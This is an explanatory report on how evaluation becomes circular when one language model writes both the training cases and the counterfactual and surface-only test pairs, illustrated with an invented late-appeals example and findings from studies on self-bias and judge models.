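# Circularity when one language model writes both the counterfactual and the surface-only test pairs

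## What the two kinds of test pair are meant to show

Testers use paired cases to find out whether a language model decides cases for the right reasons. A tester takes a case, changes one thing in it and compares the model's two decisions. The decision should change if the tester altered a fact that ought to matter, and stay the same if the tester altered only the wording or some incidental detail. The method descends from contrast sets, which are small expert edits to the questions of an existing test. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed them in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*.

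Some developers now train models on synthetic examples of expert judgment. Because experts are expensive and real case files are often confidential, a large language model invents the cases and decides them, and a second model is trained on the results. If the same large model also writes the test pairs, it determines which facts matter in both the training data and the test, so a model that has learned its mistakes can still pass. In this report, the generator is the language model that writes the pairs, and the model under test is the one trained on generated data.

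### Why a good score on generated cases proves little

A trained model is usually tested on examples held back from its training data. This guards against memorising, but not against patterns that run through the whole collection, because the held-back examples come from the same source. Gardner and colleagues give an example from a well-known set of sentence pairs, in which people had written sentences that either follow from a given sentence or contradict it. In both the training and test parts, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence follows from the other. A model can use that pattern to score well without understanding how the sentences are related. A pattern that predicts the label without being a reason for it is called an artifact.

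Medicine has many examples of the practice because patients' messages are private. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, survey the field and add thirteen case studies of their own. Nearly all of the case studies use generated text for testing as well as training, and only one reports a score on text that patients wrote. They write that a model tested the usual way has been "measured against a world its own family generated".

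Two of their studies show why such a score is weak evidence that the labels are correct. In one, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages from women recovering from a caesarean, each to fit a severity fixed in advance. When asked to grade such messages without further training, the same model scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. A smaller model trained on the messages scored 0.974. It is not known whether a nurse would grade them the same way, and the authors say the labels still need validation. In the other study, a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote messages to a doctor's office and gave the urgency of each. When later asked for the urgency of such messages, it scored 0.295, roughly what guessing among three levels would earn. A model trained on its output scored 0.81, so the labels were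 predictable from the text, but it is hard to have much faith that they were correct.

The same doubt applies to *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), where training on synthetic cases raised a model's F1 on exact diagnosis codes from 0.180 to 0.704. The gain is large, but it was measured on invented patients.

In *Enhancing and Not Replacing Clinical Expertise*, Ioanovici, Feier and colleagues (2025) tested a model on both synthetic and real text. They trained it on 100 colonoscopy reports written by GPT-4o to pick out mentions of lesions, sizes, locations and similar details. It scored 0.99 on new synthetic reports but 0.33 on real ones, even though specialists who reviewed a sample of the synthetic reports had found them close to real reports. The test was small (20 reports of each sort), and extraction calls for much less judgment than deciding a case. But gastroenterologists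 had labelled both sets by hand, so mistaken labels from a generator cannot explain the fall. The score fell because the synthetic reports used tidier sentences and fewer abbreviations.

A second problem arises when a language model also supplies the labels. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that small classifiers trained on a language model's labels did badly on the rarer categories, as did the labelling model itself. On one set of shopping texts, a classifier was 66% accurate when trained on labels from a 3-billion-parameter model and 96% accurate when trained on correct labels. The researchers could see this gap because they had correct labels to compare with. Much of it would have disappeared if the labelling model had also labelled the test set.

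### Two pairs, four outcomes

An invented example will help. An official at a housing office decides whether to accept appeals that arrive late. Applicants have 28 days from the notice of refusal, and under this office's rules no excuse extends them. But a notice sent to the wrong address never starts the deadline, so the experts look first at where the notice went. Here is a case:

> The office refused Ms Adeyemi's application on 3 March and posted the notice that day to 14 Mill Lane, where she lives. Her appeal arrived on 12 May. She explains that she misread the deadline.

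The notice reached her, the deadline ran out on 31 March, and the official should reject the appeal. Now change the address:

> The office refused Ms Adeyemi's application on 3 March and posted the notice that day to 9 Dock Street, which she had left in January after giving the office her new address. Her appeal arrived on 12 May. She explains that she misread the deadline.

The deadline never began, so the official should accept. These two versions make a counterfactual pair: they differ in a fact that should change the decision. For a surface pair, go back to the first version and change the excuse:

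> The office refused Ms Adeyemi's application on 3 March and posted the notice that day to 14 Mill Lane, where she lives. Her appeal arrived on 12 May. She explains that she spent April in hospital.

We may feel sorrier for her, but the answer is still no. A surface pair differs only in wording or incidental detail, and under these rules the excuse is incidental. Each pair also has a label that records whether the decision should change or stay the same. For a counterfactual pair, the label must also record the direction of the change, because a model that accepted the Mill Lane appeal and rejected the Dock Street one would have changed its decision but got both cases wrong.

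Put many pairs of both kinds to a model and it will tend towards one of four patterns.

| | Stays steady under surface change | Shifts under surface change |
|---|---|---|
| **Reacts to the decisive fact** | What one would see if the model had learned the judgment | The model may be reacting to edits in general |
| **Does not react to it** | The model overlooks the fact, or gives the same answer to everything | The model may be deciding on something incidental |

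Even the best result, the top left cell, calls for some caution. Gardner and colleagues point out that such tests can reveal a wrong rule but cannot confirm a right one, because nobody can write out every nearby case. For example, a model that accepts any appeal in which the address on the notice differs from the applicant's current one would pass both of Ms Adeyemi's pairs. It would also wrongly accept an appeal from someone who received the notice and moved house a week later.

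A model that never changes its verdict is easy to mistake for one with good judgment. If it rejects every late appeal, for example, it gets full marks on surface-only pairs and none on counterfactual pairs. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found a similar pattern in seven judge models, which are language models that assess other text. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but reacted to only 31.9% of those that should have. Even the best judge missed more than two in five of the edits it should have reacted to. When hedges were removed from a claim, which makes the claim stronger, the judges reacted about a fifth of the time.

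*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that eight models barely changed their rule-bound institutional decisions when the surrounding story changed, and it estimates that people were affected about a hundred times as much. An appeals office would welcome that steadiness, but it would still want to know how the models respond when the address changes.

The opposite failing is to react to everything. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes settled cases, such as obvious wrongdoing, in which people keep their view whatever details are added, while models often shift a good deal. Such a model may look perceptive if it is tested only on counterfactual pairs. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares the effect of a changed fact with a baseline, the effect of a paraphrase. If a model changes its decision in 30% of cases when the address changes and in 28% when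 the letter is reworded, very little of that 30% is due to the address.

In the bottom right cell, the model gives the same answer wherever the notice went, but changes to a more favorable one when the hospital is mentioned. Random answers could also produce this pattern. But if the excuse accounts for all the shifts, the model has learned a rule different from the experts'.

### Four decisions behind every pair

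All of this takes for granted that somebody has labelled the pairs correctly. Behind any pair stand four decisions:

1. which fact to vary;
2. how to write the edit;
3. what result to expect;
4. who checks the finished pair.

Writing the edit mostly takes writing skill. Choosing which fact to change and setting the expected result depend on a relevance rule, a view of which facts should change the decision and in which direction. People have such rules, and language models exhibit them in how they decide and label cases.

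Suppose the generator wrongly treats the applicant's reason for lateness as decisive in late appeals and the address as a clerical detail. It could then produce exactly the texts above, with the labels swapped.

| Edit | Experts expect | Generator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane becomes Dock Street | Decision changes | Decision stays |
| Misread deadline becomes hospital stay | Decision stays | Decision changes |

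Both pairs would read normally. If the same generator also checks them, there is no obvious reason it would flag either one, and a model that has copied the generator's rule will pass both pairs even though its answers are wrong.

Developers don't have to hand over all four decisions together. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of chatbot requests that differ only in the race or gender of a person mentioned. The researchers chose those attributes themselves, but one model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the edits, and another, GPT Sol 5.6, checked the pairs and labelled them under a written policy developed with domain experts. A pair is "invariant" (1,737 pairs) if both requests should get the same answer, as with cooking instructions, and "dependent" (379 pairs) if the answers should differ, as with requests for notable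 female or male filmmakers.

The remaining 466 pairs are labeled "agnostic", meaning that either treatment is acceptable, as with advice before a blind date. That third label seems worth copying, since experts on late appeals will not agree about every fact either. Demir and colleagues concede that their labels rest on contestable views about when such details should matter, but those views are set out in a policy that people helped to write, and others can read it and object.

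### Crome, a pipeline that leaves most of the decisions to a model

Crome, a method from researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, leaves far more of the decisions to a language model. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, designed it for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that training can push the chatbot towards better ones. Reward models tend to favour long or neatly formatted answers over good ones, so Crome trains them on both counterfactual and surface-only pairs.

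The method starts from questions that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. An "oracle" language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the question and both answers, then lists five attributes for judging answers to that question and gives each a weight. It then rewrites the answers along one attribute at a time, making the preferred answer worse or the rejected one better. It is told to change nothing else. A model prompted to act as an expert evaluator passes or fails each rewrite. A rewrite is labeled better than the original if the edit was meant to improve the answer, and worse if it was meant to degrade it.

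For the pairs whose differences should not matter, Crome combines two existing answers with an unrelated question. Neither answers the question, so the label is a tie, even if one is longer or better laid out. This differs from the surface pair defined above because the two answers can differ in substance. Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrases, but worry that a paraphrase can change the content by accident.

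The training objective includes both demands. Let Δ be the score of the first answer minus the score of the second, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A pair in which the first answer should win adds −log σ(Δ) to the loss, a term that shrinks as Δ grows. A tied pair adds −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], which is smallest when Δ is zero. The loss therefore penalizes the model both for missing a difference that matters and for scoring two answers differently when there is no such difference.

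Gemini makes two of the four decisions, the choice of attribute and the edit, and a model does the checking. The researchers set only the rule for ties and the principle that an upgrade should win. Their worked example, a request for a table of two causes of global warming, shows how much the choice of attribute matters. Gemini's five attributes include "Format", with a weight of 0.15, although the paper's introduction lists formatting among the superficial cues that mislead reward models. The choice is defensible because the user asked for a table, but it was still a model's judgment about relevance.

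Even the starting data comes partly from a model. Srivastava and colleagues describe their source, UltraFeedback, as human preference data, but *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) lists it among the datasets in which a model such as GPT-4 scores the answers.

Crome is a training method, however, and it was tested on two outside benchmarks rather than on pairs from its own pipeline. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench changes RewardBench's items in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding stray punctuation. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by three reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

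| Reward model | UltraFeedback, held-out part | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.55 | 81.22 | 59.97 |
| RRM | 75.20 | 82.54 | 64.68 |
| Crome | 74.02 | 87.84 | 72.71 |

Crome looks very slightly worse than its rivals on held-out data from the training source, but it is clearly better on the outside tests. So a same-source test can miss a real improvement as well as a real failure. The outside gains are also decent evidence that the reward model learned more than Gemini's quirks.

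This only partly answers the worry about circularity. The original reWordBench was not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it, using GPT-4o for some of the rewording. More importantly, the benchmarks test judgments about what makes a good answer to a fairly ordinary request, and Gemini's judgments about that are probably close to most people's. Late appeals are a harder case because the generator's judgment differs from the experts' on the fact that decides the matter, and the housing office has no benchmark like RewardBench to test against.

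## How the generator's idea of relevance returns in the test

In the late appeals, the generator and the experts treated two facts differently: the address on the notice and the reason for the delay. A slightly larger example lets us count the effect of a difference that size on a test score, and shows how a model can score perfectly even when its judgment is wrong.

### A file with ten facts

Suppose every appeal file at the housing office records the same ten facts:

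1. the address to which the office sent the notice;
2. the date of the notice;
3. the date on which the appeal arrived;
4. whether the notice mentioned the right to appeal;
5. whether the applicant signed the appeal;
6. the applicant's reason for being late;
7. the applicant's age;
8. how long the applicant has lived in the town;
9. whether the appeal came by post or by hand;
10. the length of the appeal letter.

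The experts treat facts 1 to 5 as decisive (set E), while the generator treats facts 2 to 6 as decisive (set G). The two sets share four facts, but G includes the applicant's excuse (fact 6) instead of the address (fact 1).

Let's also make some assumptions that favor the test. There is one pair for each fact, each edit changes only that fact, and changing a decisive fact would always change the decision in the starting case. For facts in both E and G, the generator and the experts agree on the direction of the change.

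The generator then writes five counterfactual pairs, on facts 2 to 6, and five surface pairs, on facts 1 and 7 to 10. A model that has copied the generator's rule passes all ten, while a model that follows the experts' rule fails two. The second model keeps its decision when the excuse changes, which the generator labeled a counterfactual pair, and changes its decision when the address changes, which the generator labeled a surface pair. It scores four out of five, or 80%, on each kind of pair.

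If the experts write the pairs instead, the results reverse. The model with the experts' rule scores 100% on both kinds, and the copy scores 80% on both because it misses the address and reacts to the excuse.

The copy's perfect score on the generator's pairs has nothing to do with how good the generator's rule is. Let M be the set of facts to which the model under test reacts. Its scores on the generator's pairs are

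- counterfactual pairs: |M ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the facts in G that are also in M;
- surface pairs: the share of the facts outside G that are also outside M.

Neither line includes E, the experts' set. A copy of the generator has M equal to G, so it scores 100% on both whatever E contains. Each set in the table has five facts, and the overlap varies. The percentages are the same for counterfactual and surface pairs.

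| Facts shared by E and G | Copy, on the generator's pairs | Experts' rule, on the generator's pairs | Copy, on the experts' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the generator is wrong about every fact in the file, and its copy still passes everything. The third column varies with the overlap, but a tester could use it only with a model already known to follow the experts' rule, and a tester with such a model would not need the test.

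The harm extends beyond an inflated score. A developer who trains two models and keeps the one with the higher score will keep the copy. If the developer then trains the other, better model on the test items it failed, that model will learn to ignore the address.

In real files, facts interact. For example, the date an appeal arrived matters only if the notice started the deadline. The generator also determines how many pairs vary each fact, and if it treats the address as a clerical detail, it may write no pairs that vary the address. The model with the experts' rule would then score 100% on the surface pairs, and the test would not show whether a model uses the most important fact in the file.

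There is some evidence of lopsided choices like this. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) looked at sentences that GPT-3.5 had rewritten to express a different relation between two things. The model chose some new relations more often than others, which left the labels badly unbalanced. The study also concluded that a model's performance on a task limits the quality of the counterfactuals it writes for that task, as one would expect if the model uses the same understanding to do the task and to write the counterfactuals.

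### Why a judge model with the same rule changes nothing

Developers often add a judge model that reads each pair, works out what the result should be, and discards the pair if the label is different. This can remove careless mistakes, such as an edit that failed to change the date. But a judge that also follows G will work out the same results that the generator wrote down, so it keeps all ten pairs and no score changes. A vote among five such judges would keep them too. The developer would also see perfect agreement between the generator and the judges, and could easily take it for a sign of quality.

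What may be more surprising is that even a judge with the experts' rule would not repair the test if all it did was delete. It would throw out the pairs on the address and the excuse, leaving eight pairs with correct labels. The model with the experts' rule would now score 100%, which is an improvement. But so would the copy, because the two pairs that could have exposed it are gone. To expose the copy, somebody has to keep those pairs and correct their labels. (Whether a judge from another model family is likely to have a different rule is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

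*A Judge Should Know What Changed* explains why the edit alone cannot settle the label. The size of an edit is no guide, since changing two words can change the verdict while rewriting a paragraph can leave it the same. The label also depends on the criterion. Making a text more formal is a surface change if the criterion is whether its claims are too strong, but a real change if the criterion is tone. Labeling therefore requires a rule about what is relevant, and the paper argues that if a model supplies that rule, "the experiment tests a model against itself". In the paper's study, human annotators decided the direction of each edit, with a minimum level of agreement (0.75) set in advance.

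One sensible response is to give the judge model less to do. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), a system that generates exam questions about time series, limits its model checker to problems such as ambiguous or off-topic questions. To reduce the risk of passing on its own reasoning errors, the checker does not judge whether the answers are correct. For late appeals, a model could flag a garbled letter or an impossible date, while people judge whether the decision should change.

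### What a circular test can still catch

The generator's pairs are still useful. In the ten-fact file, eight of the ten labels are right, so a failure on any of those eight is a real failure. A model that gives the same decision whether the appeal arrived in March or in May is wrong by both the experts' rule and the generator's, and so is a model that becomes more lenient when the letter gets longer. Few generators will label length or layout as relevant to an appeal, so a circular test can be quite good at detecting a model that relies on them.

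If two of the ten pairs have wrong labels, a low score is more informative than a high one. When a model fails five pairs, at most two of those failures can come from wrong labels, so at least three are real. In practice, the tester does not know how many labels are wrong. A model that scores 80% on counterfactual pairs may have missed the date of arrival, which is serious, or it may have correctly ignored the excuse.

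Experts can tell these apart by reading only the failed pairs, which takes much less time than reading them all. I expect most testers would find that worthwhile. It can show that a good model failed a pair because the label was wrong, but it can't reveal the copy's mistake about the address, because the copy passed every pair, including those where it made that mistake.

A circular test is also a fair check on whether training worked. If a model trained on the generator's cases fails the generator's pairs, it has not learned the generator's idea of relevance, and there is little point yet in asking whether that idea is correct.

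Even the check on length needs care. If the generator tends to add a sentence when it changes a decisive fact and to keep the length fixed when it changes a detail, a model that only reacts to added length will pass both kinds of pair. Leaks like this are common. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested simple predictors that see only the surface form of the texts, and on five public sets of labels they reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels. One set was RewardBench, on which Crome was tested. RewardBench's builders had tried to control for length by making sure that the preferred answer was never the longer one, so the rule "choose the shorter answer" was right on 59.7% of pairs. A tester should therefore measure how well length alone predicts the labels before using the pairs to detect a model that relies on length.

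### Evidence from whole benchmarks

The calculation so far uses an invented file. Several studies have measured how much a shared source inflates scores on whole benchmarks of ordinary questions and tasks. They are good evidence that the effect exists and of where it comes from, but they did not measure counterfactual pairs, so their percentages cannot be carried over to pairs.

The problem predates generated data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three well-known datasets written by paid workers, most of them dominated by a few prolific writers. Telling a model who had written each question raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points, although one of the three gains could have been due to chance. The model could also often recognise the most prolific writers from the text alone.

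Their most striking result came from a collection of science questions. They trained the model on some writers' questions, tested it on five other writers' questions, and repeated this with five different groups. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. Results in the other two collections were mixed.

Geva and colleagues also tested whether the new writers' questions were simply harder. They took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's questions into the training data. In two of the three collections, accuracy on the rest of that writer's questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. The model had done worse because its training data lacked that writer's questions, not because the questions were especially hard. Geva and colleagues therefore advised that nobody who writes training examples should also write test examples.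 A circular test breaks this advice completely, because a single writer produces everything on both sides.

### Measuring self-bias

For language models, the most useful measurement comes from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, which is also the name of their method for making generated tests fairer. They define self-bias as the extra score a model gets on a test it generated. Comparing raw scores would not do, because a generated test may simply be easier than a human one. So they first divide the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

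self-bias = (own score ÷ reference average, on the model's own test) − (own score ÷ reference average, on a human test)

For example, suppose a model scores 66% on its own test and 50% on the human test, while the reference models average 60% and 50%. The ratio of its score to their average is 1.10 on its own test and 1.00 on the human test, so the self-bias is 0.10.

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each generate one test in mathematics and one in language understanding. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures are somewhat rough because some of the models had probably seen the human reference tests in training, which raised their scores on those tests and lowered their apparent self-bias.

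They then tried to find out where the bias came from by replacing one ingredient of the human test at a time.

| Possible source | Questions | Labels | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Human, reworded by the model | Human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | The model's, reworded by o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | Human | The model's | 0.092 | 0.055 |

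Wrong labels account for about 67% of the total in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. When a model labels a question wrongly and later gives the same wrong answer, the test marks that answer correct. The ten-fact file has the same problem, except that the model's mistake there is about relevance.

The row on the choice of questions was meant to use people to reword and answer the models' questions, but Yuan and colleagues used another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, instead. The row on wrong labels does not have this weakness, since it uses existing questions and answers from human tests. The three parts in mathematics add up to 0.137, more than the 0.103 they are meant to explain, so they evidently overlap, and the percentages are shares of 0.137. For both reasons, I would trust the order of the three sources more than the exact shares.

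Shared labels could matter even more for counterfactual pairs that test expert judgment than they do in mathematics, but none of these studies measured this. A wrong answer in mathematics may be a slip that the model would not repeat, while a wrong view of which facts matter is likely to be more stable because it comes up in every case of the same kind.

### Why labelling one's own test helps

Yuan and colleagues also give a short proof that self-labelling raises scores on average. Suppose there are T models, and model i gives answer y to a question with probability pᵢ(y). If a model writes the label and later answers the question afresh, the chance that the two match is the sum of pᵢ(y)² over all answers. Call the average of this chance over the models E₁. Now let E₂ be the average when the labeller and the answerer are each drawn at random from the T models. The difference works out as

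E₁ − E₂ = (1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so E₁ is at least as large as E₂. The two are equal only if all the models answer the same way.

Suppose two models judge whether the decision changes or stays the same across a test pair. The first outputs "stays" 90% of the time, and the second does so 20% of the time. When each model is scored against its own labels, the first matches with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and the second with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, for an average of 0.75. When one model is scored against the other's labels, the probability of a match is only 0.26. If the labeller and answerer are each drawn at random, it is 0.505, so self-labelling adds almost 25 percentage points.

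The proof doesn't depend on whether "stays" is the correct answer, just as the scores on the generator's pairs didn't depend on E. The result holds only on average, though. A single hesitant model that says "stays" 60% of the time matches its own labels 52% of the time, but it would match a labeller that always says "stays" in 60% of cases.

### What a low self-bias can hide

The definition of self-bias divides by the scores of the reference models, so using it on pairs would reveal only mistakes that those models do not share.

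If the reference models all follow the experts' rule, the copy in the ten-fact file has a relative score of 100/80 = 1.25 on the generator's pairs and 80/100 = 0.80 on the experts' pairs. Its self-bias is 0.45, which is large enough to notice. But if the reference models have all picked up the generator's rule, both ratios are 1 and the self-bias is zero. The copy is wrong about the address in both cases. So a self-bias near zero means that a model gained no advantage over the others, but it doesn't show whether the labels are right.

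The same limit applies to the remedy Yuan and colleagues propose, combining tests from several generators. Their method first tries to repair each question by having other models reword it and having the generator reconsider its label after reading their answers. It then pools the questions, taking more from generators whose results agree with the pool's.

In mathematics, the self-bias started at 0.121 in the main experiment. Reconsidering the labels lowered it only to 0.111, a small reduction given that wrong labels were the largest source of bias. One likely reason is that the generator still made the final decision. All the repairs to individual questions together brought it to 0.100. Pooling the generators then cut it to 0.022, and adjusting their shares cut it to 0.014.

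With simple pooling, increasing the number of generators from three to seven reduced self-bias from 0.031 to 0.008 and raised the correlation between models' scores on the pooled test and on the human test from 0.909 to 0.937. Much of this improvement comes from dilution, because a model in a pool of seven is tested on its own labels in only about one question in seven. Dilution helps if the generators make different mistakes, but if all seven wrongly label the hospital stay as decisive in the appeal, the pooled test will contain that error from each of them.

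Pooling may need some human material to work well. In *RoSE*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) wanted to find the best generator of training data without a human-labelled test. They trained a small classifier on each generator's texts and tested it on the texts of all the others. The scores correlated at about 0.6 with scores on human-labelled tests, better than any of the simpler measures they tried. But the generators had seen ten human examples for each label. Without those examples, three of the simpler measures were better at picking the best generator.

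*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which smaller models did better on data they had generated themselves, but larger models did not. If that held in general, the problem might fade as models improve. That is hard to rely on, however, because the next study found self-bias in three of the strongest models of 2025.

### Writing the test and scoring it

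A model can supply a test's texts, its scores or both. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated these roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in four languages with little written material online, including Bemba and Aymara. Each model then translated all the texts into English.

In one version of the experiment, the model only wrote the texts, and an independent program scored the translations. In the other, the model did both. Xu and colleagues measured self-bias in places on a three-model ranking, so a value of −0.5 means that a model ranked half a place higher on its own test than on the other two models' tests.

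| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writes the texts and scores the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing the texts gave each model a modest advantage, and scoring the translations as well increased that advantage, to nearly six times its size for Claude. Every model ranked itself first when it did both, though they cannot all have been the best. Xu and colleagues had no human rankings for these texts, so they treated the average judgment of the other two models as correct, even though those models are also biased.

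The advantage from writing the texts seems to come from repetitiveness. Each model was told to vary topics and styles, but in Bemba and Aymara it kept reusing its own phrases, which it then translated better than the other models did. When Xu and colleagues kept only the most varied quarter of the texts, the advantage shrank for all three models and disappeared for Claude.

The effect was much weaker in languages the models handle well. On chatbot questions in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude each showed almost no self-bias when the same model wrote and scored the test. But GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about a fifth of a place too high, nearly the same as in Bemba.

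For a housing office that works in English, this is probably reassuring about style. But Xu and colleagues measured how well models translate and chat, and a model can write varied, natural letters while failing to identify which sentence in them matters. Fluent English does not help it work out, for example, that a notice sent to the wrong address never starts the deadline.

Research on search engines illustrates what happens when a system adopts the tester's own judgments. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used 60 search systems from a 2024 competition. Both people and a language-model grader called Umbrela had judged how relevant the systems' results were. At first, the two largely agreed about which systems were better. They disagreed on the order of about 8% of system pairs, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.84 (1 means the rankings are identical).

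Dietz and colleagues then re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's grades and used the same grades to score them again. Disagreement with people rose to 18% and tau fell to 0.63. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by people's.

Human judgments confirmed that the re-sorting had made the systems better. I think developers will most likely face a similar situation. Training on a good generator's cases may well improve a model, but the circular test will then overstate the improvement, and developers will have no way to tell how much of the measured gain is real.

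*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), which also studies search, found the same tendency when language models wrote both the queries and the relevance judgments. Systems built on language models often scored too high on these tests, especially when the relevance labels were synthetic. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that most of the harm comes from the labels.

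Some benchmark developers already take steps to avoid this. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on body movement in first-person video, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write questions and also tested that model. Its developers therefore had the model fill in fixed templates, and took both the right and the wrong answers from existing annotations of the videos.

### The closest study of pairs

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) studied edited texts of the kind this report covers in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* They had GPT-4-Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests that people had written. One of them, CondaQA, has questions about the meaning of negation, each with a passage and three edited versions of it. The first version rephrases the negation and keeps the meaning, so it and the original work like a surface pair. The second changes what the negation applies to, and the third removes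 the negation, so both can change the answer.

The test was not circular in the way the ten-fact file was. GPT-4-Turbo did the writing but did not determine the labels. The researchers fixed the kinds of edit in advance, and one researcher discarded invalid edits. Three people then answered each question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which at least two agreed.

In a blind comparison, language researchers preferred the generated paraphrases 32% of the time and the human-written ones 19% of the time, with the rest ties. But the generated version was mostly easier for models. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly for the original passage and all three edits.

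| Model | Human-written version | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (the generator) | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5 | 38.6 |

The ranking changed completely, with Llama going from best of the five on the human-written version to worst on the generated one. The three models that gained are all from OpenAI, like the generator, while the two that lost are from other developers. This pattern fits the idea that models related to the generator share some of its advantage, although Gill and colleagues do not draw that conclusion and the samples are too small to establish it. The percentages imply about 44 sets of passages in each version, so GPT-4-Turbo's gain of six points amounts to two or three sets.

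Humans supplied the labels in all of this, so the differences must come from how the passages and questions were written, which Yuan and colleagues found to be the smaller part of self-bias. If GPT-4-Turbo had also decided which edits should change the answer, its mistakes would have been an additional source of error, and neither the scores nor the readers' preferences would have revealed them.

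## Finding the facts on which generator and experts disagree

A shared relevance rule causes harm only where it is wrong. In the ten-fact file, the generator and the experts disagreed only about the address and the excuse. A tester who picked five of the ten facts at random would miss both of these 22% of the time. It therefore makes sense to look for the disputed facts first and write most of the pairs about them.

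### Two lists for the same cases

The tester picks some realistic cases and asks the experts to decide each one. The experts then list which facts would change the decision if they were different, and which way the decision would go. The generator does the same for these cases, and neither side sees the other's list.

A fact may appear on only one list because the other side forgot it. So the tester merges and shuffles the lists, then asks both the generator and the experts for the decision before and after each change. An expert who hadn't thought of a hospital stay can now say that it doesn't affect the decision. The tester counts a disagreement only where the answers still differ.

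In Ms Adeyemi's first case, the notice went to Mill Lane, the appeal arrived on 12 May, and both sides reject it. The table gives each side's decision after a single change.

| Change to the case | Experts | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| The notice went to 9 Dock Street, her old address | Accept | Reject |
| She spent April in hospital | Reject | Accept |
| The appeal arrived on 28 March | Accept | Accept |
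| The notice did not mention the right to appeal | Accept | Accept |
| She handed the appeal in at the desk | Reject | Reject |

The first two rows supply the most informative pairs, with the experts' answers as the expected results. A few pairs from the other rows are still useful, because a model that fails them has missed something nobody disputes.

In her second case, the notice went to Dock Street. The experts accept this appeal, but the generator rejects it because 12 May is long past the deadline. If the appeal had arrived on 28 March, both would accept it. The date therefore changes the generator's decision but not the experts', so they disagree about whether the date of arrival matters, though they agreed on this in the first case. The generator handles dates correctly, and the disagreement comes entirely from the address. A tester who counted the date and the address as separate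 disagreements would exaggerate how far apart the rules are.

This is why the generator and the experts should both decide the starting case as well as the changed one. The starting cases should include some that the experts accept and some that they reject, because a change may not matter if the outcome is already settled. For example, a missing signature makes no difference to an appeal that the office is rejecting anyway.

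### Where the lists can mislead

Showing the experts the generator's list and asking for corrections would be quicker. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decision support for hospital patients, clinicians similarly reviewed criteria that a model had written for judging answers. They reworded 2.9% of the criteria on accuracy and added another 5.3%. On completeness, they reworded 2.4% and added none.

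The experts may have made so few edits because the model's criteria were nearly right, or because people who start from a finished list tend to think about what is on it. We can't tell from the edits which explanation is correct. If the list leaves out the address, an expert correcting it has to notice the omission, which is harder than writing the address down unprompted.

The generator's list may also differ from how it decides. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), for example, four models judged 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. Retelling a dilemma from a different point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts, while small surface edits changed 7.5%. Few models would list whether the story says "I" or "the main person" if asked what matters in a quarrel.

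So the tester should also have the generator decide both versions of each case in separate sessions, and compare those decisions with its list. One changed decision is weak evidence, since the models in that study gave a different verdict about 4% to 13% of the time when asked the same thing again. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it also changed 22.8% of the verdicts on unaltered dilemmas. The tester should therefore use the prompt with which the generator labelled the training data, because the model under test learned from those labels.

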